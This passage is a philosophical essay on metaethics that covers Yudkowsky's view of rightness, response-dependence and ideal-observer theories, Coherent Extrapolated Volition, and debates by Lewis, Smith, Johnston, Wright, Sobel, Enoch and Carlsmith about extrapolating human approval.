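If "right" stands for this function, someone can ask whether the function is right. G. E. Moore raised this open question against every definition of "good" in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Yudkowsky answers that some such questions are worth asking and others only seem to be. We may have to find out whether an event was right, for example by learning whether the child on the railway line survived, or by working through a complicated moral argument. But if we ask why happiness is good, and replace "good" with what it stands for, we get something like "Why does happiness match {happiness + survival + justice + individuality + …}?" He compares this to asking why 4 = 4 instead of the sensible question of why 2 + 2 = 4.

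On his account, the phrase "that big function" and the word "right" refer to the same computation, but nobody can see this because nobody can write the computation out. If someone could write out both in full, the result would be "A = A". In *Inseparably Right* he also explains why goodness seems to be something beyond life, truth and happiness. People can find a counterexample to any rule they propose. No single value, or even five, settles whether a complicated event is good, so people conclude that all of them together couldn't settle it. He thinks goodness consists of everything we value, added together, and nothing more.

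None of this shows that his account of rightness is correct. A reader of *Inseparably Right* complained that one could make the same speech to a creature that cared only about making paperclips, and tell it that "good" means "maximizes paperclips". That creature, too, would be asking whether A = A if it asked whether paperclips are good. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) credits Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons with reviving the open question argument in the early 1990s. They imagined a planet whose inhabitants use "right" much as we do but follow a different standard, which raises the question of how people with different functions could disagree.

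By 2012 several philosophers had told Yudkowsky that his view resembled rigid designation. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he replies that he doesn't see it that way. Someone who thinks of Euclidean geometry whenever she hears the word "numbers" has attached the word to a different subject, but she isn't saying anything false. Similarly, he wants to talk about equal division and the other things that matter to fairness, whatever word people use for them. A theory of how "fair" refers therefore seems to him an unnecessary step. He also holds that everything is either physics or logic, so he has little interest in designation until someone explains it in those terms.

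Part of this dispute is about words, since Yudkowsky and his critics agree that the standard stays the same when we describe other worlds. But the difference matters to an approval theorist. Under rigidification, kicking dogs is wrong in the dog-kickers' world because people here disapprove of it. It is hard to see why our disapproval should matter to dogs in a world we will never visit. Yudkowsky can say that the kicking is wrong because it hurts the dogs. Euthyphro said that the gods love pious acts because they are pious, and Yudkowsky likewise says that we approve of right acts because they are right, so he gives up the approval theory.

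Yudkowsky also argues that rightness is a matter of logic. If all the moral truths were carved on a stone tablet and a vandal recarved it, killing babies would not become good, and we can't think of any other physical change that would make it good. He reasons that logical truths are similar, because nobody can coherently picture a world where one is false.

This inference is too quick, because a moral standard could be immune to vandals without being a matter of logic. According to Kripke, water is H2O in every possible world that contains water, so nobody could change this by rearranging matter. Yet chemists had to discover it by experiment and could not have proved it by logic alone. Believers in an independent standard also accept that recarving the tablet would change nothing, and many of them deny that moral truths are logical truths.

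### Whether fixing the standard answers the worry

The dog-kickers might have their own philosophers, who define their word "right" by what people in their world actually approve of. The verdict on an act would then depend on who is speaking.

| Whose approval fixes "right" | Kicking dogs in our world | Kicking dogs in their world |
|---|---|---|
| Ours | wrong | wrong |
| The dog-kickers' | right | right |

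Without rigidification, both groups would say that kicking dogs is wrong in our world and right in theirs. Rigidification changes what each group says about the other, but not what it says about itself. We still say, truly, that kicking dogs is wrong here, and they still say, truly in their sense of the word, that it is right there, so local approval determines the verdict in both worlds.

The two notions of necessity in Davies and Humberstone's title correspond to two questions about the dog-kickers. We can ask what would be true in their world, given what our words mean here, or what people could truly say if theirs were the actual world, so that "actually" referred to it. Under rigidification, kicking dogs would be wrong in their world, but if their world were the actual one, people could truly say "kicking dogs is right". Someone who fears that her morality is an accident of how humans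 developed is usually worried about the second question.

Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, found this use of rigidification unsatisfying. He held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A theorist can specify that "we" are people with the dispositions that humans actually have, but Lewis thought that this made the worry harder to express without removing it. If we had been disposed to value different things, we could still have tied the word "value" to our own dispositions. In one good sense we would have meant the same by it as we do now, and we would have spoken truly when we applied it to the things that we now find worthless.

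Smith (1989) makes a related complaint in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, written for the same symposium. He dislikes people who grin constantly, but he would readily get rid of this dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive. He would not so readily give up his dislike of people who don't care about justice. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that he also dislikes himself in the possible worlds where he cares only for himself. Smith replies that this "does nothing to remove the arbitrariness of that dislike", because in one of those worlds he dislikes his actual self for caring about anyone else. Each self can extend his attitude to every possible world, so neither can use this to show that the other has gone wrong.

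Smith thinks we need to be able to say that the selfish man makes a mistake. A resident of Leningrad may love her city, but it would be absurd for her to disapprove of a Berliner who doesn't want to live there. If caring about justice were like loving Leningrad, disapproving of unjust people would be equally absurd. Smith concludes that moral disapproval makes sense only if reason itself requires moral concern. To show how this might work, he suggests a principle of limited altruism, according to which there is something desirable about relieving a person's pain whenever one can. Lewis was unimpressed by this sort of solution, because he thought that calling the disposition to value genuine values a part of "rationality" was only juggling terms.

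Lewis's complaint also applies to a fixed computation. Ord asked Yudkowsky where the question he identifies with "should" comes from. In the comments under *Inseparably Right*, Yudkowsky argued that whether someone has pulled the child off the railway line doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs or feelings, and that this is the kind of fact he means by "good". A reader objected that if Yudkowsky had started with a different belief, he would have given the name "morality" to a different question. The child's rescue is a fact whatever anyone feels, but the reader wanted to know why this fact should be the one that counts. Yudkowsky had already said in the same discussion that his metaethics is objective without being universal, so he accepts that a different mind could have started with a different question, but he denies that this gives us any reason to abandon ours.

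A comparison with arithmetic may help defend the view that human approval makes an act right. A reader of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* argued that it doesn't, because he or she could check a calculator's answer to 19 times 103 by counting 103 rows of 19 pebbles, but had only the moral calculator to examine when working out a moral answer. But counting pebbles also depends on a human ability, and someone who counted badly would get the wrong total. Smith makes a similar point about the sum of 7 and 5. Our answering "12" depends at some level on a disposition that we have to take for granted, and we don't conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary.

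However, the pebbles can contradict the calculator, and then we have to find out which is wrong. In morality we can also find mistakes by comparing our verdicts on similar cases, or by asking how we would feel if somebody did the same to us. But these checks all rely on moral judgements that come from the same source, whereas we can check the number of pebbles by weighing them or giving them out one at a time to 1,957 children.

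### Explaining approval by rightness

Socrates' own argument was about explanation, and rigidification doesn't answer it. Mark Johnston, who contributed to the symposium with Smith and Lewis, later developed a modern version, the missing-explanation argument, in "Objectivity Refigured" (1993) and revised it in 1998. Applied to an approval theory, it goes like this.

1. According to the theory, we can know a priori that an act is right if and only if people would approve of it in suitable conditions.
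2. People would approve of rescuing the drowning man because it is right, and in saying so we give a genuine explanation.
3. If the theory is true, this explanation amounts to saying that people would approve of the rescue because they would approve of it.
4. That is no explanation, so the theory is false.

Johnston made the same kind of argument about colours. We think that tomatoes are disposed to look red to us because they are red. If being red were just being disposed to look red to us, this explanation would be as empty as Euthyphro's account of what the gods love. Adding "actually" doesn't help, because it would still be empty to say that people are disposed to approve of rescues because people are actually disposed to approve of them.

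Despite this argument, an approval theorist can still explain one person's approval of an act by saying that the act was right. If someone falls asleep after taking a tablet, we learn something from being told that she did so because it was a sleeping tablet, since she might have been tired already or have believed that any tablet would work. Similarly, a man may approve of a particular rescue because it was right, in the sense that people generally would approve of it, and not because the rescued swimmer was his brother. But the theorist can't explain in this way why people generally approve of rescues. Saying "because rescues are right" would be like saying that sleeping tablets make people sleep because they have the power to make people sleep.

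Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied to Johnston in *Found: The Missing Explanation* (1993). Other critics have denied that the explanation he wanted was empirical. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepts that the argument succeeds against response-dependence as philosophers had usually formulated it, but thinks they had formulated it badly. He compares his recommended change to the move from behaviourism to functionalism in the philosophy of mind. A simple behaviourist holds that to be in pain is to be disposed to wince and cry out, so she can't explain this disposition by the pain. A functionalist can say that a man winces because he is in pain, since she holds that pain is the inner state that makes people wince and cry out.

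An approval theorist could make the same change by defining rightness as the feature of acts that makes people approve of them. If people approve of rescues because they save lives, then saving lives is at least part of what rightness is, and she can now explain people's approval of rescues by saying that rescues are right. But she must change her answer to the question about the canal. Saving a life now makes the rescue right, and people's approval only helps her identify which feature rightness is.

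A theorist who has answered Johnston still needs to decide whether to rigidify, because a different feature of acts causes approval in the dog-kickers' world. If "right" refers to whatever causes approval in the world described, kicking dogs is right there after all. If it refers to the feature that causes approval in the actual world, kicking dogs is wrong there, but Lewis can repeat his complaint.

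Yudkowsky has less trouble explaining why we approve of an act. He can say that we approve of rescuing the child because the child will live, and that a child's living is one of the things "right" stands for. Our brains respond to rescues similarly to the way a calculator that adds correctly shows 5 because 2 and 3 make 5. But a dog-kicker could explain his approval in the same way, using his own word in place of "right", so being able to give such an explanation shows only that a person's approval responds to something other than itself, not that it responds to the right thing.

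### When judgement determines the facts

Approval theorists can accept that some facts hold whatever anyone judges, and still claim that moral facts depend on judgement. The British philosopher Crispin Wright asked what would establish this claim. If people's best judgements about a subject always agree with the facts, this might be because the judgements determine the facts, or because good judges are skilled at detecting them. Wright called this the Euthyphro contrast in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). For morality, he would begin with a statement of this form: if certain conditions hold, an act is right if and only if a person in those conditions judges it to be right.

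A theorist who says that judgement determines the facts must then meet four requirements.

1. We must be able to know the statement a priori.
2. The theorist must describe the conditions in a substantial way. She can't describe them as "whatever conditions it takes to judge correctly".
3. Whether the conditions hold must not depend on which acts are right.
4. There must be no better explanation of why the judgements and the facts agree.

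The ban in the second requirement excludes a trick that would work for any subject. An astronomer will judge the number of stars correctly under whatever conditions it takes to judge it correctly. We can know this without observing any stars, and it doesn't follow that astronomers decide how many there are. An approval theorist may be using the same trick when she says that right acts are the ones people would approve of if nothing had gone wrong with their approval. To avoid it, she needs to say what could go wrong, such as missing information, drunkenness or fear.

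Colours meet the third requirement fairly well, because we can describe daylight and typical human eyesight without first settling which things are red. Shapes meet it less well. To judge whether a large box is square, someone may have to walk round it, and the box must keep the same shape as she does. Whether conditions are good for judging shape therefore depends on facts about shape. This suggests that she discovers the box's shape, and that her judgment doesn't make it square.

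Moral judgement seems to face a similar difficulty, as Wright recognised. A man may be calm, sober and well informed and still approve of cruelty. If a theorist adds that the judge must have a good character, she is using a moral fact to decide whose judgements count. If she leaves character out, she has to accept whatever the calm, well-informed man approves of. The evolved dog-kickers could satisfy conditions that required only information and sobriety.

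The fourth requirement is a problem for the approval theorist even if she finds a suitable list. Suppose that all well-informed people approve of giving painkillers to patients after surgery. They might agree because any sensible person can see that painkillers relieve suffering and that suffering is bad. If that is the better explanation, their agreement doesn't make the treatment right. The approval theorist has to show that suffering counts against leaving the patients in pain only because of the judges' own reactions.

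Yudkowsky doesn't need to meet Wright's requirements, because he doesn't think anybody's judgement determines what is right. He compares moral judges with calculators, which can get sums wrong. An approval theorist can't agree with him, because she thinks approval makes acts right. She still has to say how much the people who approve must know, how they should reason and what sort of people they should be.

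## Extrapolating what people would approve of

An approval theorist could count everyone's approval as it stands, without conditions. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that if an act is wrong for you simply because you disapprove of it, you can't be mistaken about right and wrong. Moral progress is then impossible, and there is no point in reflecting on a moral question, because your present answer is already correct. A man wondering whether he was right to put his father in a nursing home could settle the question by noticing that he approves of having done it.

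Extrapolation allows for people's current approval to be mistaken. The man may approve of his decision only because he has never seen how the staff treat residents at night. If he would condemn it after seeing that, he is wrong to approve of it now.

### Observers, advisers and volitions

The American philosopher Roderick Firth developed an early version in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). He argued that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. An ideal observer is an imaginary judge, not an improved version of a particular person. He knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all vividly. He has no personal stake, no feelings about particular people and no inconsistent views, but is otherwise a normal human being. If two sisters both want their late mother's piano, he knows which of them plays it and how much the other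 would miss it, and he isn't fonder of either. His reaction determines what is right for everyone, so both sisters may be wrong about who should get the piano.

Nick Zangwill has argued that theories of this sort can't make sense of acting from duty, and *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) tries to answer him. Suppose one sister gives up the piano because that is the right thing to do. If Firth is correct, she seems to be giving it up because an ideal observer, who doesn't exist, would approve. A defender can reply that she doesn't need to think about the observer and can act on the facts that would move him, such as her sister's love of playing.

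Peter Railton begins with what is good for a person and then turns to morality. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his body and surroundings, and reasoned perfectly about how to get what he wanted, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual one because the two have different needs. Someone who knows every street in Paris doesn't need a map, but she would want her ignorant self to buy one. Railton then defines right acts as those that people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and also counted equally the interests of everyone the acts might affect.

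In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also starts from a person's own desires. He imagines a fully rational version of her, who has no false beliefs, knows every relevant truth, and has made her desires more coherent by looking for general principles that would justify them. She has reason to do whatever this version would want her to do in her actual situation. Smith's example is a man who has just lost at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit the winner. A fully rational man would cross the court and shake hands. But the actual loser would hit his opponent if he went near him, so his fully rational self wants him to leave at once. Smith thinks that all fully rational people would want the same things for someone in a given situation. He accepts that if they wouldn't, there are no moral facts of the kind people take for granted.

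Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a very advanced AI, not a definition of "right". The AI would start from the wishes of all humankind and work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up more closely together. It would then act on the wishes that many people strongly shared and few strongly opposed. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his wish for the diamond. Yudkowsky admits that the procedure may find nothing that humankind coherently wants.

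### Choosing the corrections

These theorists correct different things. Firth takes away all personal attachments, whereas Smith lets people keep whatever desires survive reasoning. Yudkowsky consults people's wishes about what sort of people to be, which Railton doesn't mention. Many other changes are possible, including harmful ones such as a head injury. A theorist has to say which changes make people better judges of right and wrong, which seems to require a standard of what is right.

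A writer on LessWrong posed this as a dilemma for both ideal observer theories and coherent extrapolated volition. If the corrections give people moral knowledge, the theory is circular. If they give people only non-moral knowledge and better reasoning, one can still ask whether what the corrected people approve of is good.

The circularity is obvious when a theorist says that the judges must be fair or wise, and Wright's requirements already exclude such conditions. It is harder to spot in a word like "unbiased". A father will rescue his own daughter from a burning house before a stranger's child. If "bias" means any feeling that leads people away from the right answer, nobody can say whether his love is a bias without first deciding whether he acts rightly. If it means any special feeling for particular people, his love is a bias, but the theorist must explain why moral judges shouldn't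 have such feelings.

Firth answered this by looking for the ideal observer's qualities in the procedures that people already treat as rational for settling moral questions. For example, a judge steps aside when her brother is the defendant, and people distrust a verdict given in a rage. This approach keeps moral words out of the definition and shows that Firth did not make up the list of qualities to suit himself. But it relies on people's present view of what makes a good judge. If that view is mistaken, the ideal observer can't correct it, because his qualities are based on it.

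A theorist might require judges to be disinterested because disinterested people condemn slavery. Her definition of morality would not be circular, but she could not use the judges' verdict on slavery as evidence that slavery is wrong, because she would not have chosen them if they had given any other verdict.

If she chooses the conditions without looking at the verdicts, nothing guarantees that the verdicts will be moral. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, found a possible example while studying the Hopi people of Arizona for his book *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Children there tied strings to captured birds and played with them roughly, often until the birds died, and adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the adults' attitude, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. He may have missed one, or the adults may have known that birds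 feel pain without ever having pictured it vividly. But if he was right, people can agree on the facts about a bird's suffering and still disagree about whether it matters.

### When the order of arguments changes the verdict

A theorist who appeals to what people would approve of if they were fully informed must also decide how they receive the information. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the arguments a person comes to trust may depend on the order she hears them in, her mood, or whether she has just had coffee.

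An invented example shows how this could happen. A woman is wondering whether it is right to send seven-year-olds to boarding school. Her credence that it is right (her confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1) starts at 0.5. Argument A, about the friendships the children make, would raise it by 0.2. Argument B, about how many of them cry at night and never mention it, would lower it by 0.3. Like many people, she stops listening to arguments once she has more or less made up her mind, which in her case happens when her credence rises above 0.6.

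- If she hears A first, her credence rises to 0.7. She then ignores B and stays at 0.7.
- If she hears B first, her credence falls to 0.2. She still heeds A and ends at 0.4.

If she approves of a practice when her credence is above 0.5, she approves of boarding school in one case and not in the other. She started with the same values and heard the same two arguments both times, and those values don't determine which argument she should hear first.

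One might reply that her refusal to listen is a fault that extrapolation should correct. The table shows what happens if she is more or less willing to listen.

| She stops listening above | Final credence, A first | Final credence, B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The order no longer matters if she keeps listening up to 0.8. But refusing to listen can be sensible. A man who is sure that torturing prisoners is wrong has good reason to refuse to hear a tenth argument for it from a speaker who could make anything sound convincing. To decide whether the woman is being stubborn or sensible, the theorist needs a view about which arguments deserve a hearing.

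The theorist might instead try to treat the two orders equally, but two ways of doing so, neither of which favours A or B, give opposite results. If the woman hears both arguments at once, while her credence is still 0.5, she heeds both and ends at 0.4, so she disapproves. If the theorist averages the results of the two orders, the woman's credence is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, so she approves.

### Enoch's question and Sobel's answer

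In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks a more basic question: if people's responses are what make things good or right, why correct those responses at all? He compares correcting them to making sure that a watch has a good battery. People do this because they want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be as accurate as any other, and nobody would have this reason to change the battery.

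Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) discusses the four answers that Enoch considered. The natural answer is that better-informed people judge more accurately. Enoch replies that this makes sense only if there is something independent for them to judge, which these theorists deny.

Another answer is that idealized theories get better results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a theory needs something else in its favour, because enough adjustment could make many theories match our convictions. A theorist who starts with people's actual responses and corrects them wherever they give an unwelcome verdict is making ad hoc adjustments of this kind.

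When we can't decide whether something would be good, we try to imagine it more fully. David Lewis took this to support his idealized theory. Enoch thinks a better explanation is that people assume, perhaps wrongly, that imagining something fully helps them detect a value that is already there.

Finally, the theorist can admit that her account departs from ordinary thinking about value and offer it as an improvement that preserves most of what people care about. Enoch accepts that his argument doesn't defeat theories of this kind. Sobel replies that Railton, Brandt and Lewis all presented their theories this way, so Enoch's concession applies to several leading theories.

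Sobel also gives his own reason for idealizing. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are badly matched. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, not the one she would get. Sobel argues that a desire formed with an accurate idea of its object is more genuinely a desire for that object. So someone who thinks that desires make things good for people already has a reason to prefer informed desires, and doesn't need to assume that there are independent facts about what is good.

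Sobel illustrates this with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the taster clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case she has just brushed her teeth. The tester can do all this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. These precautions help the taster find out what each ice cream is like, which is a matter of fact, and they don't assume that one flavour is the right one for her to prefer. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory's results would be unlikely to choose full information as the condition, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

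Enoch also thought that theorists of this kind should prefer actual desires, because they wanted to tie a person's good to the person herself, and her fully informed self may be almost a stranger to her. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors to a town ask residents which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because her better-informed desires would feel alien to her.

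This seems a good answer to Enoch's objection about information. It explains why a theorist would correct Lonnie's ignorance about milk without assuming an independent fact about what he should want. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that the difficulty remained. He noted that philosophers who build moral facts out of our responses rarely let all our actual responses count.

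But Sobel's argument gives less support to an approval theory of rightness. He defends it only for theories of well-being, although he believes that it extends to theories of what people have reason to do. People who approve of an act aren't usually predicting what it will be like for them. If slave-owners learned exactly what slavery is like for the slaves, many might be unable to keep approving of it, but a sadist who learned the same thing might approve all the more. Sobel's argument gives the theorist a reason to inform both the slave-owner and the sadist, but no reason to make either of them disinterested or kind. Informing people, the correction that is easiest to justify without moral assumptions, therefore leaves the sadist as cruel as he was.

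The ice cream test also differs from the boarding-school example. Toothpaste changes how ice cream tastes, so a taster who has just brushed her teeth has a false idea of what the ice cream is normally like. The woman who hears about the friendships first has let one true consideration crowd out another, but she may have no false beliefs, and no fact about boarding schools can show that her judgment is distorted.

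There may also be no such thing as complete knowledge of what every option is like. Sobel himself raised this problem in an earlier paper. Someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody, so she can't know what all of them would have been like.

### Carlsmith's search for an authoritative procedure

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that things are valuable, relative to a person, because an idealized version of that person would value them. The view covers everything a person might value, not just right acts. It had been Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

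Carlsmith asks readers to take full information seriously. No human brain could hold it, so he imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines. It can't explain why, except by hesitantly comparing the patterns to happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass, and the being solemnly warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. If an independent standard existed, the warning could be right or wrong by that standard. On the view Carlsmith is examining, the warning is right if the being is the properly idealized version of him, and he can't tell whether it is.

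More familiar cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel reliably turns generous people into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. A generous woman learns that she would become an egoist if she read it, and would then be glad she had read it. Full information seems to include the novel, but she may regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing. Ruling out any influence that could have persuaded her of anything, as a hypnotist might, seems too broad, because people grow fond of whichever town they grew up in, and we don't usually think that someone has tampered with their minds. It also might not rule out the novel, which persuades readers because of what is in it.

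Carlsmith considers three ways to find an authoritative procedure. One is to identify it without consulting anybody's attitudes. Full information is the strongest candidate, since a person who has it knows all the facts. But she may still be torn between loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger, and if facts alone couldn't settle this before, more of them may not help. She could decide by adjusting her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But she would still have to choose how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong conviction about a case. Scientists may prefer simple theories because such theories have often turned out to be true, but that is no reason to prefer simple moral principles if there is no independent moral truth.

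The theorist could instead let each person's present attitudes determine how to idealize that person. Yudkowsky does this in part when he refers to the people we wish we were. But people also have conflicting wishes about who to be. A man may wish both to be more forgiving and to be less of a pushover. It is also unclear why his wishes about his desires should overrule the desires themselves. If he wants his rival to fail and wishes he didn't, he just has two conflicting desires. And if his present views about how to reflect are final, they can't be mistaken. Yet some people would choose a procedure that protected their current beliefs from further evidence.

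The theorist could ask which procedure the idealized person would choose, but she needs to know how to idealize him before she can ask. This is like using the best voting system to elect the best voting system. Requiring that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it rules out little, which is why Carlsmith calls self-ratification "too cheap." Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well be grateful for the brainwashing, because it led him to care about paperclips.

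There is no natural point at which to stop adding supervision. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten check each step, one can ask why not use a hundred copies or add another layer of checkers. People ordinarily stop deliberating when they run out of time or money. But here the result is supposed to determine what is valuable, so an arbitrary stopping point makes the standard arbitrary too.

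Carlsmith accepts that much of this may not matter in practice. Plausible versions of him might disagree about a lot and still agree that he shouldn't spend his life eating bricks. A reader suggested that a person start with changes she already trusts and let each slightly improved version of herself choose the next one. This is sensible advice for someone exhausted or under threat, since almost anyone would agree that she should rest first. But the reader also thought that every such change involved a value judgement, and that harder questions would return after the obvious improvements.

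Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealized selves as advisers, whom they are free to ignore. A friend was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. On this view, people must partly create their values by choosing them, instead of trying to discover what some other version of themselves would choose.

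That is a reasonable way for a person to use the thought of a wiser self, but it doesn't save the approval theory. If the friend may reject what his extrapolated self approves of, that approval doesn't determine what is right. Carlsmith also says that a creative choice of this kind is in a sense infallible, so the last step removes the possibility of error that theorists introduced extrapolation to allow for. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

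### Whether any procedure is neutral

Writers on LessWrong have argued about the choice of method as a practical problem. One essay urged whoever builds a very powerful AI not to impose their own values on the future. If the ancient Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, later moral progress would have been impossible, and the essay's author thought it would be just as bad for any modern society to do the same. He hoped for a process of reflection that would reach much the same conclusions whoever started it.

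A critic replied that there is no neutral procedure. He borrowed a comparison from the American essayist Scott Alexander, who likened moral principles to train lines near San Francisco. The Red and Green lines share a route as far as West Oakland, then go to different cities. A passenger who has never gone past West Oakland hasn't needed to decide which line she is following. Similarly, making people happy and respecting their choices usually require the same acts, but they would conflict if someone invented a machine that would make everybody happy against their will. The critic thought that people's past judgements don't determine how to extend their principles to such cases, and that whoever chooses an extension relies on their own values. He accepted this, since he thought that most procedures were bad and that people should use their values to pick a good one.

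A defender of the essay distinguished two meanings of "neutral". He agreed that no procedure is free of values, and that there is no reason to favour human values over those of termites unless one already cares about humans. But he thought a procedure could still avoid being arbitrary from a human point of view, and he guessed that the important moral questions would involve few or no arbitrary choices. He expected people to agree, after reflection, that slavery is wrong. They might never agree on whether chocolate is better than vanilla, but they wouldn't need to, because each person could have the flavour she liked.

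This reply works well for ice cream but less well for religion. The defender also expected Catholics to give up their faith after reflection, because he thought it false, while a Catholic would expect reflection to lead the defender to the Church. The defender may be right about what a better-informed Catholic would believe, but his confidence that people would converge depends partly on his own opinions about what they would come to believe.

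He also compared morality with chess, since two people can disagree about the rules while talking about the same game. The critic pointed out that someone who is unsure about a rule of chess can look it up, and would have no doubts left after looking up every rule. Someone who is unsure whether he cares about the suffering of fish should learn more about fish, but he may know everything about them and still be unsure. The comparison therefore assumes that people's moral concerns are already as definite as a rule book, which the critic denied.

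In a separate discussion, participants argued about whether logical consistency deserves special authority. One proposed that people should start with changes to themselves that seem good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and move cautiously towards changes that are harder to reverse. They could keep an unaltered copy of themselves with the power to veto anything alarming. Another participant liked this as a plan but objected to treating its result as what is really right. Most people say that their moral views should be consistent, but they also say that it would be wrong for anyone to torture their families, and they don't regard this as less important than consistency. Claiming that they would put consistency first if they thought for longer assumes that thinking for longer has authority.

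If all reasonable procedures led to the same verdicts, it would hardly matter which one a theorist chose. Smith needs something like this to be true, and Yudkowsky's proposal depends on at least some agreement. In "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even favourable conditions probably wouldn't lead most people to accept the correct moral view and act on it. They see even less reason to expect convergence if there are no moral facts independent of human attitudes, because then nothing in particular would draw people together. People share much, including most of their biology, so an approval theorist can reasonably expect some agreement, though nobody can yet run any of these procedures to find out how much.

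Agreement would not fully remove the problem of method either. Nobody expects a person to reach the same verdicts after brainwashing as after patient discussion, so the theorist can claim only that the reasonable procedures agree. The theorist must then say what makes a procedure reasonable. Ruling out lies and sleep deprivation would exclude brainwashing, but it might not exclude the novel that turned generous readers into egoists, which contained no lies and may not have kept them awake.

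## Whether evolution hit a moral target

Even a careful extrapolation of human approval has to start with human beings as natural selection made them. If they turn out, after long reflection, to care about love and fairness, natural selection may seem to have done surprisingly well. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (July 2008) is about whether that impression makes sense.

Neither speaker simply gives Yudkowsky's opinion. The sceptic defends claims that Yudkowsky makes elsewhere in his own voice, such as that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. But a reader might take the marvelling speaker for the author, because Yudkowsky puts the sceptic's lines in quotation marks and calls the sceptic "you". A month later, Yudkowsky used the marvelling speaker's phrase "moral miracle" to describe his own view.

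### From amazement to a moral miracle

The marvelling speaker asks how a universe without love or intelligence could have produced minds capable of love. Others agree that natural selection produced such minds but find this depressing. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (2010) describes a demon who appears in hell every hundred years to tell its inmates that this is also the hell they left behind. If he is right, human morality is an illusion, because natural selection has "no shred of interest in morality" and humans are just its most talkative monkeys.

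The sceptic sees no mystery, so the marvelling speaker looks for kinds of love that don't seem to help anyone's genes. Mothers sometimes adopt children and love them. The sceptic replies that people don't try to maximize their number of descendants, and that for most of history nobody knew genes existed. They act on feelings that helped their ancestors reproduce, and a baby can evoke those feelings whoever its parents are. The speaker adds that some people die for their friends, which seems likely to remove such devotion from the population. The sceptic answers that people can often tell a true friend from a fair-weather one, and are true friends only to those who seem likely to return the friendship. Someone with many true friends is more formidable than someone with many fair-weather allies, so sincere devotion can be useful on average even though it kills some of the people who feel it.

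Gandhi is harder to explain. The sceptic says that humans evolved to argue about what the group should do, and that this ability, combined with empathy, a sense of fairness and a liking for simple principles, could lead someone to conclude that one should not hurt people at all. The marvelling speaker complains that this could explain any behaviour, which seems fair, since the sceptic could have told much the same story if Gandhi had raised an army. One reader thought that the sceptic won the exchange overall but was avoiding saying "I don't know". Another offered odds of five to one against the sceptic's claim that people like flowers because flowers grow on fertile land where there is food. However, the charge of circularity doesn't depend on these explanations, because it requires only that something shaped human values without aiming at what is right.

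The marvelling speaker still finds it amazing, and the sceptic asks whether this means that some shadowy figure directed evolution. The marvelling speaker says no, but the sceptic argues against the idea anyway. A figure who wanted evolution to produce love must have got that preference from somewhere, so the figure must have evolved too, and we would be no closer to an explanation. A reader pointed out that this is too quick, because we might be living in a computer simulation, and minds in the world outside the simulation might not need to evolve. Another reader replied that this would replace something we can explain with something we can't.

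The marvelling speaker then asks how something as ugly as evolution could do anything so beautiful. The sceptic answers that nothing in the sound waves of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor marks them as beautiful, and that only human brains measure their beauty. The sceptic then argues that the speaker's wonder is circular. Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, but it was not precise enough to give humans that single goal. They ended up with what the sceptic calls "a thousand values", including happiness and the lives of others. Then they looked back and marvelled that an uncaring process had produced creatures who cared about these things. In a revised version of *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, the sceptic describes this as amazement that "your values coincide with themselves."

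The marvelling speaker has a good answer, which is that even if the reasoning is circular, it is still amazing that this circle arose rather than another, and that people praise love instead of hate. The sceptic thinks this is amazing only to someone who expects "a ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values at all, to prefer love too. The marvelling speaker suggests that altruism matters because it gives life a higher meaning than selfishness does, but a mind with no values wouldn't care about higher meaning either. The sceptic also doesn't think it would help if people had evolved to detect a value beyond themselves, because it would be too great a coincidence if that value matched what human beings favour.

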